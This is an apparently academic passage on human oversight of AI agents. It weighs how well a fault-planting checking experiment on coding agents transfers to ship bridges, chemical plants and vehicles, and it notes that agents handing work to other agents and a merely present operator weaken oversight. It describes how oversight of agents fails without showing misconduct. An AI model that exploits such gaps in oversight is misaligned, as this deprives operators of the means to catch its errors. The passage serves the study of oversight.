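A programmer can test a doubtful function on an invented refund without anyone losing money, but an officer can't try a turn to see whether the ship hits the fishing boat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible and that reviewing their outputs does not reliably catch them, so people have to supervise while the agent is working, which leaves less time. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems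 In Military Command and Control* that agents which hand work to other agents shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. They add that an operator's presence does not show that anyone is overseeing the system.

The stages of checking apply well to a ship's bridge. Confirming that the turn obeys the regulations is equivalent to the compulsory checks, and glancing over the chart is a general check. The relevant test is comparing the radar with the list of vessels the system used, though the officer may still see the extra echo and mistake it for a wave. An experimenter who makes the system omit a vessel can record which of these steps the officer reached before the deadline. The officer doesn't have the minutes that programmers have for testing and repair, and so needs to know beforehand what kind of vessel the system misses.

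The numbers transfer less well because the coding tasks were short and the researchers invented the faults. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks with indirect measures. Success also ranged from 8 to 75 percent across the six faults, so a different choice of faults would have given a different average.

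Planting faults during real operations is harder in plants and vehicles than in airport screening. When a screener reports a planted gun, the system immediately identifies it as a test, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. Missing a planted gun doesn't endanger the aircraft. A wrong nitrogen setting planted in a chemical plant could damage the tank if the operator accepted it, so the software would have to block the setting before it reached the valve. The test could also distract the operator from a real alarm. In plants and vehicles, planted faults therefore belong mainly in simulators. Planting 100 per person there would take 50 sessions if each session had 20 proposals and one in ten was wrong.
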